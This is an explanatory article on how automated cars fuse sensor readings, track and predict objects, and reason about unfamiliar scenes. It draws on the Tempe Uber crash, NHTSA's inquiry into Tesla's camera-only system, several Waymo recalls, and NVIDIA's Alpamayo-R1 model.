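Voting works better for broken equipment. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) calculates how long various combinations of three sensors and three computers would keep working. It concludes that a two-out-of-three arrangement of both is the most suitable, because a majority allows the system to check its own inputs. If one of three identical units fails, the other two can outvote it. Voting is less suited to a camera facing the sun, because the camera still works and the radar and lidar are different kinds of sensor.

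Voting on what the car should do can fail even more clearly. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology, gives the example of three systems that propose turning left, turning right and going straight, which leaves no majority. In its alternative, a primary system plans a path, a guardian checks it, and a fallback supplies another path if the guardian rejects the first. This avoids the three-way split but relies heavily on the guardian checking paths correctly.

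### When one cause affects several sensors

The 63% result holds only if the radar and lidar make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that one in twenty of the radar's false alarms has a cause that also produces a false lidar detection, such as a large sign that, seen from just below the top of a hill, appears to be in the lane. The lidar would then confirm about 495 of the 9,899 false radar reports in the example instead of about 10, and the probability of an obstacle would fall from 63% to 3.3%.

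Testing each sensor on its own would not reveal that about half of the lidar's false alarms now coincide with the radar's, because the lidar's overall false-alarm rate can still be 1 in 1,000.

Many things can cause errors in several sensors at once. Heavy rain weakens both cameras and lidar. A wrong clock or a badly measured mounting position can shift several sets of readings. Training can also carry one sensor's errors over to another. If a camera-based occupancy network is trained on labels made from lidar scans that missed thin chains, it may learn to treat the space as empty.

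### Measuring the conflict itself

A 50% probability of an obstacle can mean that the car has no useful readings or that two good readings contradict each other. Dempster–Shafer theory separates these cases. For each sensor, the software divides a total weight of 1 among "obstacle", "free" and "either", where "either" gets the weight that the reading leaves undecided.

To combine two sensors, the software multiplies every weight from one by every weight from the other. The product of "obstacle" and "either" counts towards "obstacle", because both can be true together. The product of "obstacle" and "free" supports nothing, and the sum of all such contradictory products is the conflict:

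*K* = Σ *m*₁(*A*) *m*₂(*B*), over every pair *A*, *B* that cannot both be true

The software drops this share and divides the remaining weights by 1 − *K*, so they add up to 1 again. In the example below, the radar assigns 0.7 to "obstacle" and 0.3 to "either".

| | Camera with a clear view | Camera in glare |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's weights | free 0.6, either 0.4 | free 0.05, either 0.95 |
| Conflict *K* | 0.42 | 0.035 |
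| Combined weight for "obstacle" | 0.483 | 0.689 |
| Combined weight for "free" | 0.310 | 0.016 |
| Combined weight for "either" | 0.207 | 0.295 |

The conflict nearly disappears in glare, which is right, because a camera that can hardly see does not contradict the radar.

The combined weights are less trustworthy. They ignore how rare obstacles are, so "obstacle" gets 0.483 in a situation where the Bayesian example gave 0.18%. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh also pointed out that dividing by 1 − *K* can give absurd results when the conflict is large. In a driving version of his example, the camera software gives 0.99 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to "plastic bag", while the lidar software gives 0.99 to "post" and 0.01 to "plastic bag". The bag is the only option to which both give any weight, so the rule gives it a weight of 1, and the car would drive into what is almost certainly a pedestrian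 or a post.

It therefore makes more sense to use the conflict as a warning alongside a Bayesian estimate than to use Dempster–Shafer weights as the estimate. A count of disagreements can also serve as a warning. In the example, the radar should report an object on about 1% of empty stretches where a camera with a clear view reports none. If this happens on 5% of stretches over an hour's driving, the assumed error rates are probably wrong, perhaps because the radar is out of position or the camera lens is dirty.

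Someone may also cause a disagreement on purpose by spoofing a sensor, which means making it register an object that is not there or miss one that is. The error rates above describe accidental failures, so they are a poor guide to attacks in which a person chooses when and where a sensor fails. Having several kinds of sensor makes spoofing harder, because a false object would have to match in position, size and motion on all of them. Software can also check whether the object moves as a solid thing should and blocks the view of what is behind it. But a fixed rule for settling conflicts is a weakness. If one sensor always overrides the others, an attacker needs to fool only that one, and if any lone report stops the car, a single false reading can strand it in traffic. In a safer design, the car relies less on a sensor that keeps failing these checks, drives more cautiously and saves the readings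 for engineers to examine.

### One kind of sensor or several

Tesla has dealt with disagreement between types of sensor by removing all but one type. It began leaving radar out of the Model 3 and Model Y in May 2021 and out of the Model S and Model X in 2022, according to Electrek (2025). It also disabled the radar in cars it had already sold. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* relays a Washington Post report that engineers tried to talk Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, out of the change, and that crashes and near misses increased afterwards. The Post based its report on interviews with former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts, and the passages InsideEVs quotes include no crash rates.

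Musk explained his reasoning most clearly in August 2025, after Uber's chief executive argued that a lidar unit now costs only about $500 and asked why Tesla didn't include one, as Teslarati reported. Musk replied that lidar and radar make cars less safe because of "sensor contention", and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?"

In the Bayesian example, no sensor needs to take priority every time. A lone radar echo counts for little when the camera has a clear image and for more when the camera is blinded. If the software has accurate error rates for its sensors, adding another sensor cannot make its decisions worse on average, because the software can ignore the new readings.

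Musk's argument is stronger if the software assumes the wrong error rates. Suppose the radar's true false-alarm rate is 5% and the software assumes 1%. After a radar report, the software will calculate a 0.9% chance of an obstacle when the true figure is 0.18%, and the car will brake needlessly more often. A company could reasonably decide that its radar is too crude to be worth this trouble. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* cites a similar earlier remark by Musk that radar had lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. That is an argument against poor radar or poor fusion, but it doesn't show that cameras alone are safer than cameras with a good radar and lidar.

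Removing radar prevents disagreement between radar and camera, but the uncertainty remains. A low sun can hide an obstacle from a camera-only car, which then has no radar reading to contradict the empty image. The car has lost one of the signs that its camera is not working properly.

Waymo, which runs robotaxis without drivers, takes the opposite approach. Its cars carry 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*. Tesla's planned Cybercab will rely on eight cameras alone, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, called lidar and radar "an additional safety net" (Mathews, 2025, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*). He showed videos in which lidar detected people about to enter the road whom the cameras had missed, and the cars stopped or steered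 away. The cars resolved the disagreement correctly in these examples, but Waymo chose them, and they don't show how often lidar produces false alarms.

Mobileye argues in *True Redundancy* that in most cars with several sensors, each sensor contributes part of a single picture of the surroundings, so the sensors complement one another but can't replace one another. Mobileye instead builds one complete picture from cameras and another from radar and lidar. It has tested each system in cars that drive on that system alone. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the arrangement to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment.

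Using two separate sensing systems is attractive because, if each fails with probability *p* and the failures are independent, both fail together with probability *p*², as *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye aim for about one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours of driving. Two independent systems could reach that figure if each failed about once in 32,000 hours, because 32,000 × 32,000 is roughly a billion. Mobileye therefore says that it needs only tens of thousands of hours of data to validate each system, and that cars which merge their sensor data earlier need hundreds of millions.

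But this reduction in test data depends on the camera and radar-lidar systems failing independently. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) derives the same reduction and calls this condition the "catch". If one in a hundred of the camera system's failures has a cause that also makes the radar-lidar system fail, both will fail together about once in 3.2 million hours, more than 300 times as often as the target allows.

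It would be very hard to rule that out by driving. Engineers would have to show that the radar-lidar system fails in no more than about one in 32,000 of the hours in which the camera system fails. The camera system fails in only one hour in 32,000, so collecting enough of those hours on ordinary roads would again take about a billion hours of driving. Evidence that the two systems fail independently therefore has to come mostly from engineering analysis and tests in deliberately difficult conditions. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) treats overlooked shared failures as the main threat to claims of this kind.

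Two systems reduce misses only if the car reacts when either one reports an obstacle, but then it also reacts to the false alarms of both. If it reacts only when both report an obstacle, it has fewer false alarms but misses everything that either system misses. Mobileye's separation of the two systems makes disagreements easy to see, but the car still has to resolve them.

### The inquiry into Tesla's system in poor visibility

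The most detailed public evidence on the camera-only approach comes from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In October 2024, it opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. In March 2026, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that often precedes a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles.

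The inquiry concerns Tesla's degradation detection, the software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. In the example, this software would have to switch the car to the glare figures for its camera. In a car with radar, repeated echoes with no match in the image could suggest that the camera is impaired, but Tesla's software has to detect this from the camera images alone.

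By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA also found crashes in Tesla's records that happened in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes there may be more, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

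Tesla started work on an update to the software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which happened in November 2023. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It has also said that a newer technique, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had installed this technique or in which cars.

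These findings show that the cameras can fail without the system noticing in time. The crashes are also a reason to think that radar would have helped, since it is the sensor least affected by these conditions, but they do not establish that a car with radar would have avoided them. NHTSA gives no crash rate per mile for these conditions and no comparison with similar cars that have radar, and a human driver facing the same sun might also have missed the vehicle ahead.

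In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla to explain what each sensor had contributed since 2020 and how far the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also demanded everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of using vision alone. The letter does not describe the document's contents in any detail.

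The letter also asks whether changes that reduced false braking caused the system to miss more real hazards. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed a separate inquiry into needless braking, noted that some of Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with the 2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras only. This doesn't prove that the switch caused the needless braking, but it is some evidence against the claim that removing radar made the cars' behaviour more reliable.

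Other evidence doesn't settle the argument either. Thirumalai said that nobody can compare Waymo's system statistically with another, because the companies don't publish comparable safety figures. By mid-2025, Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver and Tesla about 7,000, but the companies also differ in their software, maps and choice of roads. In June 2026, a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind Tesla's claims for FSD weak and misleading. In November, Tesla said that a new component in FSD version 15 had improved the rate of safety-critical interventions 25-fold. Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* pointed out that Tesla did not explain what it was comparing.

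Musk acknowledged in October 2026 that Tesla's camera-based system has trouble detecting small, dark animals on grey asphalt at night, Yeniçağ reported. This is similar to the problem on the dark road, where lidar or radar might provide the missing evidence. It falls partly outside NHTSA's inquiry, which excludes ordinary darkness that headlights can deal with.

The most useful comparison would be between Teslas with and without radar in the same conditions, and Tesla may already have the data. In its letter, NHTSA asks for any reduced-visibility tests from before or after the 2021 change and for comparisons between versions of the system. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those for the tests and the "Radar Saves Us" material. The engineering analysis was still unresolved when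 Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) covered it after a mid-October crash.

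## Why do cars sometimes mishandle things they have already detected?

A car can drive into an object even when several of its sensors agree about it. Mistakes in tracking an object, predicting its path or judging how bad a collision would be contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and to several of Waymo's recalls since.

### How a label becomes a forecast

Tracking runs in a loop. The software predicts where each object should be at the next reading, compares that with the new detection and corrects its estimate. The simplest prediction assumes constant velocity:

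*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *v* Δ*t*

Here *x* is the object's position and *v* is its velocity. An ordinary lidar scan doesn't measure velocity, so the tracker has to compare at least two scans to estimate it. Radar measures closing speed, which is of little use for estimating how fast someone is crossing the road at a right angle.

Constant velocity is a fair guess for the next second or so. Beyond that, the forecast depends on what the object is. Cars can't slide sideways and mostly follow their lane. Cyclists usually ride with the traffic but may swerve, and a pedestrian can turn in a single step. So the software uses the object's label to choose a motion model, which is a set of assumptions about how that kind of object moves, and often a goal such as "continue along this lane".

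Suppose an object is 6 metres to the left of the car's path and moving towards it at 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking pace. If the software labels the object a pedestrian and has measured its velocity, it predicts that the object will be in front of the car in 4.3 seconds. If the software labels the object a vehicle, it may predict that the object will continue straight along the next lane. If the software has no velocity for the object, it may predict that the object will stay 6 metres away, and the planner would then have no reason to brake, just as with the vehicle forecast.

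When an object's label changes, the software can keep the object's track and switch to a different motion model. It can also discard the track and treat the object as new, as Uber's test car did, but then it has no velocity estimate until more detections arrive.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe at a point with no crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

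According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's software labelled objects "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicycle" or, if they were unknown, "other". It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it. The software assigned no goal to an "other" object, treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

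| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, and outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
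| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Each time the system changed its label for her, it lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the system still relied on the assumption that vehicles follow lanes. Between 4.2 and 3.9 seconds before impact, a person walking at a normal pace would have moved only about 40 centimetres, which was evidently too little to outweigh that assumption.

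The correct label might not have been enough either, because the software assigned pedestrians an explicit goal, such as crossing the road, only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian from one reading to the next.

The recorded speeds show that the car had time to stop, but the wrong forecasts used it up. At the first detection the car was roughly 108 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h, so gentle braking of about 1.8 m/s² would have stopped it in time. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could build up at 5 m/s³. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it could have started braking as late as 2.2 seconds before impact. At that point the software still expected a bicycle to ride past in the next lane.

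At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object on its right. At 1.2 seconds it no longer could, and avoiding the pedestrian would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. The software classed this as an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second delay in braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

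After that second, the software would brake up to its limit if that could still prevent the crash. If not, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. Tempe police estimated that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 *g* on that road. Braking that hard from the start of the emergency, with 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take effect, would have cut the impact speed to roughly 30 km/h and given her slightly longer to get clear.

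The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

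The operator was supposed to intervene when the software failed. She looked down towards the centre console 6 seconds before impact, just before the first radar detection, and looked up again about 1 second before impact. She had spent 34% of her driving time on public roads looking down towards the console. The software did not alert her when action suppression began. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

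Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It removed action suppression, allowed hard braking even when a crash was unavoidable and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In a replay of the sensor data, the new software identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash its developers had already studied.

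### A pickup that pointed the wrong way

Waymo's first recall involved a towed pickup whose movement the software predicted wrongly. According to Waymo (2024), a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling the pickup on 11 December 2023. The pickup faced backwards and sat at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

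Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup because their software wrongly predicted how it would move, according to the company's explanation in *Two driverless cars crash into the same truck, prompting first Waymo recall* (Cuthbertson, 2024). Engadget's *Waymo issues recall after one its self-driving taxis crashed into a pole* reports that Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. This probably means the software relied too much on the direction the pickup was pointing. A vehicle's heading is normally a good guide to where it will go next, but this pickup was following the tow truck.

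If that is right, the software needed to give more weight to where the pickup was actually going, and a better label such as "pickup" would have made no difference. The second collision also shows that a rare case matters more for a fleet than for one human driver, because every car with the same software is likely to make the same mistake.

Waymo began sending out a software update that December, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported, and filed the recall in February 2024. Waymo did not describe how the update changed the prediction in its public explanation.

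### Poles, gates and chains

A car can mishandle even a stationary object, whose motion it doesn't have to predict. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car struck a utility pole at 13 km/h while pulling over in an Arizona alley. Engadget reports that the software had given the pole a low damage score and had failed to account for the alley's hard edge. The planner uses a damage score of this kind as a measure of how much a collision with an object would matter. A low score makes sense for a leaf, because a car that avoided all contact with leaves would keep braking for them in autumn.

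The poles in this alley stood at street level with no kerb in front of them, so a planner that relied on kerbs to find the edge of the drivable area had little information about where it was. Waymo changed how its software responds to poles and similar permanent objects and improved its maps, according to Zonebourse's *Waymo rappelle 672 véhicules à conduite autonome après une collision en Arizona*. The recall covered all 672 of its driverless cars.

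On faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they possibly couldn't cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Waymo's recall over gates and chains is harder to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributed the collisions to how the system detected the object "or" how it responded, and left the field for the cause blank. Some cars may have missed a thin chain, while others may have detected a gate but misjudged it. These failures need different remedies, but outsiders cannot use the filing to count them separately.

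Waymo says its software release of 7 November 2024 "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but does not give a rate. The last of the 16 happened on 11 December, while Waymo was still installing the release across the fleet. The filing does not include that car's software version.

### The officer behind the traffic

On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The car moved off once the intersection appeared clear and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which gives this account of recall 26E087, concludes that the system had not stored the officer's gesture.

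The natural reading is that the car forgot the signal, but the sequence of events also fits a car that stored the signal and wrongly treated it as expired. A longer memory would fix the first problem, and a better rule for when an order ends would fix the second. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed an update on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November. The company said only that the update was meant to strengthen how its cars handle such intersections. The recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

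The car may never have detected the other vehicle before moving off, so remembering past detections might not have helped. The software also needed to allow for traffic in areas hidden from the car's sensors.

### Design rules and their costs

The clearest lesson from the Tempe crash is that the software should keep an object's track when its label changes. The object's past positions were measured, and a new label doesn't make those measurements wrong. But a new label sometimes means a new object. If the tracker has merged a parked van with a pedestrian stepping out from beside it, the pedestrian is given the van's history and appears to be standing still. The reverse error can give a parked van a pedestrian's velocity and cause needless braking. A sensible compromise is to keep the history after a label change but widen the margin of error until new detections show whether the old track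 still fits.

Software can also avoid choosing a single label. For each object, it can calculate

P(in path) = Σₖ P(class *k*) × P(in path | class *k*, past movement)

The invented figures below are for an object in the next lane that the software can't classify with confidence.

| Class | Probability of the class | Chance of entering the car's path | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.009 |
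| Bicycle | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| Unknown | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 |

The total chance is about 19%. A system that used only the most likely label, "vehicle", would use 2% instead. A 19% chance may not justify emergency braking, but it is a good reason to start slowing down.

The software can then use the object's movement to correct the weight it gives each motion model. Suppose it gives 90% to "following the lane" and 10% to "walking across". Half a second later, the object has moved 0.7 metres sideways, exactly as the walking model predicts. If the typical measurement error is 0.3 metres, the walking model fits this reading about 15 times better, and its weight rises to 63%. A second such reading, with an independent error, raises it to 96%. The same method might have helped with the towed pickup, because a model that relied on the pickup's heading would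 have kept making bad predictions, and its weight would have fallen.

Almost everything beside a road has some chance of entering it. If a car passes 50 parked vehicles, each with a 2% chance of hiding someone about to step out, there will be one such person on average, but a car that braked for every possibility would crawl. The software also can't compute every possible outcome. Ten objects with four possible futures each have over a million combinations, so it has to discard most of them and may discard the one that matters.

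A car should treat a solid object it cannot identify as something to avoid and something that might move. Uber's "other" label did nearly the opposite. The pole collision suggests a similar default for damage, in which the car should assume a collision would be serious unless good evidence shows that the object is soft or light. This rule carries the clearest risk of false alarms, because harmless objects take up space too. In an alley lined with bushes, a car that avoided all contact might not get through.

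Uber's experience after the crash is some evidence that the risk is manageable at low speeds. Uber told the NTSB that removing action suppression, along with its other changes, had not increased hard braking for false emergencies. It was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, and had restarted on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A slower car has more time to check a doubtful object before it needs to brake hard, so the result doesn't apply to faster roads.

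Software should track hidden objects and remember instructions in different ways. A pedestrian who disappears behind a lorry for 3 seconds could be about 4 metres from where the car last detected them, so the software should enlarge the area where they might be. An officer's order to stop should hold even while the officer is hidden, until the officer gives a new signal or the car has clear evidence that the officer has stopped directing traffic.

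But a car that remembers people it can no longer see can keep waiting for someone who has already left. If an officer directing traffic walks away behind a bus, the car may block the intersection until a remote worker intervenes. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, also asks what should happen if someone directing traffic who isn't a police officer waves the car through a red light. If the car wrongly obeyed that signal, storing it would prolong the mistake.

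Designing a car to keep out of the way also has risks. Waymo gave its cars features that prevent them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Some of the cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo said this could happen when the software calculated that the waiting car might be in the bus's way, as quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*.

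## Can the car work out what an unfamiliar scene means?

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris from the road. In a traffic break, patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across every lane to keep other traffic behind them. A driverless Waymo tried to get past. It edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and an officer swerved into the gap, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. TecnoAndroid reports that the car also moved briefly onto the shoulder before officers blocked that too.

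The Highway Patrol confirmed that several officers used their cars to block the Waymo, which then stayed back with the other traffic, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. The popular video may make the car look more aggressive than it was, because one repost labels its footage as sped up, according to Richman's *San Francisco Waymo Tries to Pass CHP Cars Holding Back Freeway Traffic*. The California DMV still cited the incident when it banned Waymo from the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

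A patrol car is a familiar object, and the Waymo probably detected these, since it was looking for a way around them. The difficulty was understanding what they were doing. A driver can usually overtake slow vehicles when the road beside them is open, but these were holding traffic back. Hogan, who writes for InsideEVs, was also confused by his first traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind because an officer swerving with lights on probably didn't want to be passed.

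Waymo had prepared for freeways by working with the Highway Patrol on protocols and training its software on many synthetic variations of driving scenes, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. But an earlier case on the same freeway shows that a fixed rule about police cars would not have been enough. On 30 August 2025, a grass fire closed Interstate 280 in both directions near Woodside, and officers escorted stranded southbound drivers the wrong way back to an exit. A Waymo carrying a passenger at first tried to keep driving south, according to The Almanac's *officer steers wayward waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025). The right response was to drive the wrong way along the freeway, which a car should almost never do.

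### From an image to a reason and a path

Some developers hope to handle such scenes with vision-language models. The software converts each camera image into a form that a language model can process alongside words. The model then generates text about the scene, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is trained on a vast amount of text and images, which describe many more situations, including police roadblocks, than any company's driving records do. A vision-language-action model also produces a path for the car to drive.

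The chip company NVIDIA describes a model of this kind in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). It works in three steps:

1. The model takes in two seconds of recent driving, with images from two forward-facing cameras and the car's own motion.
2. It generates a short explanation, about 40 tokens long in the timing tests, that gives a driving decision and its causes.
3. A second network uses the scene and the explanation to produce 64 future positions, a tenth of a second apart. It does this by choosing an acceleration and a curvature for each step, so that the path is one a car can physically follow.

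At the traffic break, a useful explanation would be something like "stay behind the patrol cars because they are holding back every lane".

NVIDIA trained the model to explain its driving decisions by using 700,000 video clips labelled with decisions and their causes. The labels could include only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision, so that the model would not learn reasons that became clear only afterwards. Models such as GPT-5 produced most of the labels, and people verified about a tenth of the data.

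NVIDIA selected these clips using a list of 16 driving situations, none of which involves police directing traffic. The closest match to a traffic break is slowing for a vehicle ahead. The list also includes preparing to change lanes, typically for reasons such as passing a slow vehicle, but the model should not learn to do that at a traffic break. The model would have to rely on its more general training to understand the patrol cars.

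### Buying time for a slower answer

The car keeps moving while it generates an explanation of the scene. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) gave an early description of a two-speed design that handles this delay. A fast check runs continuously, looking for anything unusual. When it finds something, it starts a slower reasoning model, and the planner keeps several safe fallback paths available until that model finishes.

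The fast check converts a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar descriptions close together. It then compares this embedding, *e*, with stored embeddings *e*ᵢ from ordinary operation:

*s* = −maxᵢ (*e*ᵢ · *e*) / (‖*e*ᵢ‖ ‖*e*‖)

The fraction is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and smaller when they differ, so a higher *s* means that the closest stored scene is less similar to the current one. In the tests, Sinha and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary scenes fell below it. The other 5% are false alarms, about 30 a minute at ten checks a second, though many would be repeats.

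After an alarm, the slow model decides whether to carry on or choose one of the fallbacks. The planner has already calculated a path to each fallback, and these paths are identical for the first *K* time steps, where *K* is the longest time the slow model may take. The vehicle follows this shared part while it waits, which usually means slowing down. If staying behind the patrol cars were one of the fallbacks at the traffic break, the car could not start to pass them before the slow model finished, because passing would rule out that fallback.

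Sinha and colleagues tested the planner in 500 simulated drone flights with a limit of 1.5 seconds for the slow model. The planner allowed for this delay, and in every flight the drone reached the fallback that the model had chosen. The success rate was 23% with a planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the delay, and 15% with one that looked for a fallback only after the danger was known.

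Real delays can be much longer than 1.5 seconds. In the same work, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average to reason through a scene over a network connection, and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. *Alpamayo-R1* reports 99 milliseconds on a powerful workstation graphics card. The table shows how far a car travels at a steady speed during such delays.

| Delay | At 50 km/h | At 80 km/h | At 105 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
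| 0.099 s (Alpamayo-R1) | 1.4 m | 2.2 m | 2.9 m |
| 1.5 s (limit in the drone simulation) | 21 m | 33 m | 44 m |
| 3.1 s (GPT-3.5) | 43 m | 69 m | 90 m |
| 18.9 s (GPT-4) | 262 m | 420 m | 551 m |

On the dark road, an answer after 3.1 seconds would leave 21 of the 90 metres. Braking at 7 m/s² takes about 35.

NVIDIA's figure largely removes the objection about delay, as long as the explanation is short. Generating the 40 tokens takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds. At the same rate, an explanation ten times as long would take 0.7 seconds, in which a car at 80 km/h travels nearly 16 metres. A very strange scene may need an explanation that long. Alpamayo-R1 also generates an explanation for every input, even on an uneventful road. NVIDIA suggests that later versions could do so only when a scene is dangerous or ambiguous, which would bring them closer to the two-speed design.

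A two-speed system also depends on the fast check flagging the unfamiliar scene. Sinha and colleagues tested such a check on simulated street images with anomalies such as a stop sign pictured on a billboard. With perfect descriptions of the objects in view, the best version caught 95% of the anomalies and wrongly flagged 5% of the ordinary images. A version that used the images directly caught 86% at the same false alarm rate. But when that version's stored examples came only from other routes, its false alarm rate rose to 57% because it flagged unfamiliar streets as anomalies.

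A traffic break has nearly the opposite problem. A list of the objects in one image would contain police cars, other cars and a freeway, all ordinary. Only the police cars' weaving is strange, so the fast check would need a description of how the vehicles had moved over several seconds.

### Predicting a path and driving it

Most results for these models are open-loop. The model proposes a path for a recorded scene, and researchers compare it with what the human driver did or with paths that people rated. The proposal has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator, where its mistakes change the situations it faces later.

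*Alpamayo-R1* compares the same small model trained with and without explanations. In difficult open-loop scenes, explanations reduced the average distance from the human driver's path over about six seconds from 0.99 to 0.87 metres, and in more ordinary scenes from 0.83 to 0.79. These figures use the closest of six proposed paths. Researchers can identify that path only because they know what the driver did, but a car has to choose one without knowing this. In another of NVIDIA's tests, the path the model rated most likely was about 2 metres off.

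The closed-loop test used 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each.

| Result in simulation | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which the car left the drivable area | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between events of either kind | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |

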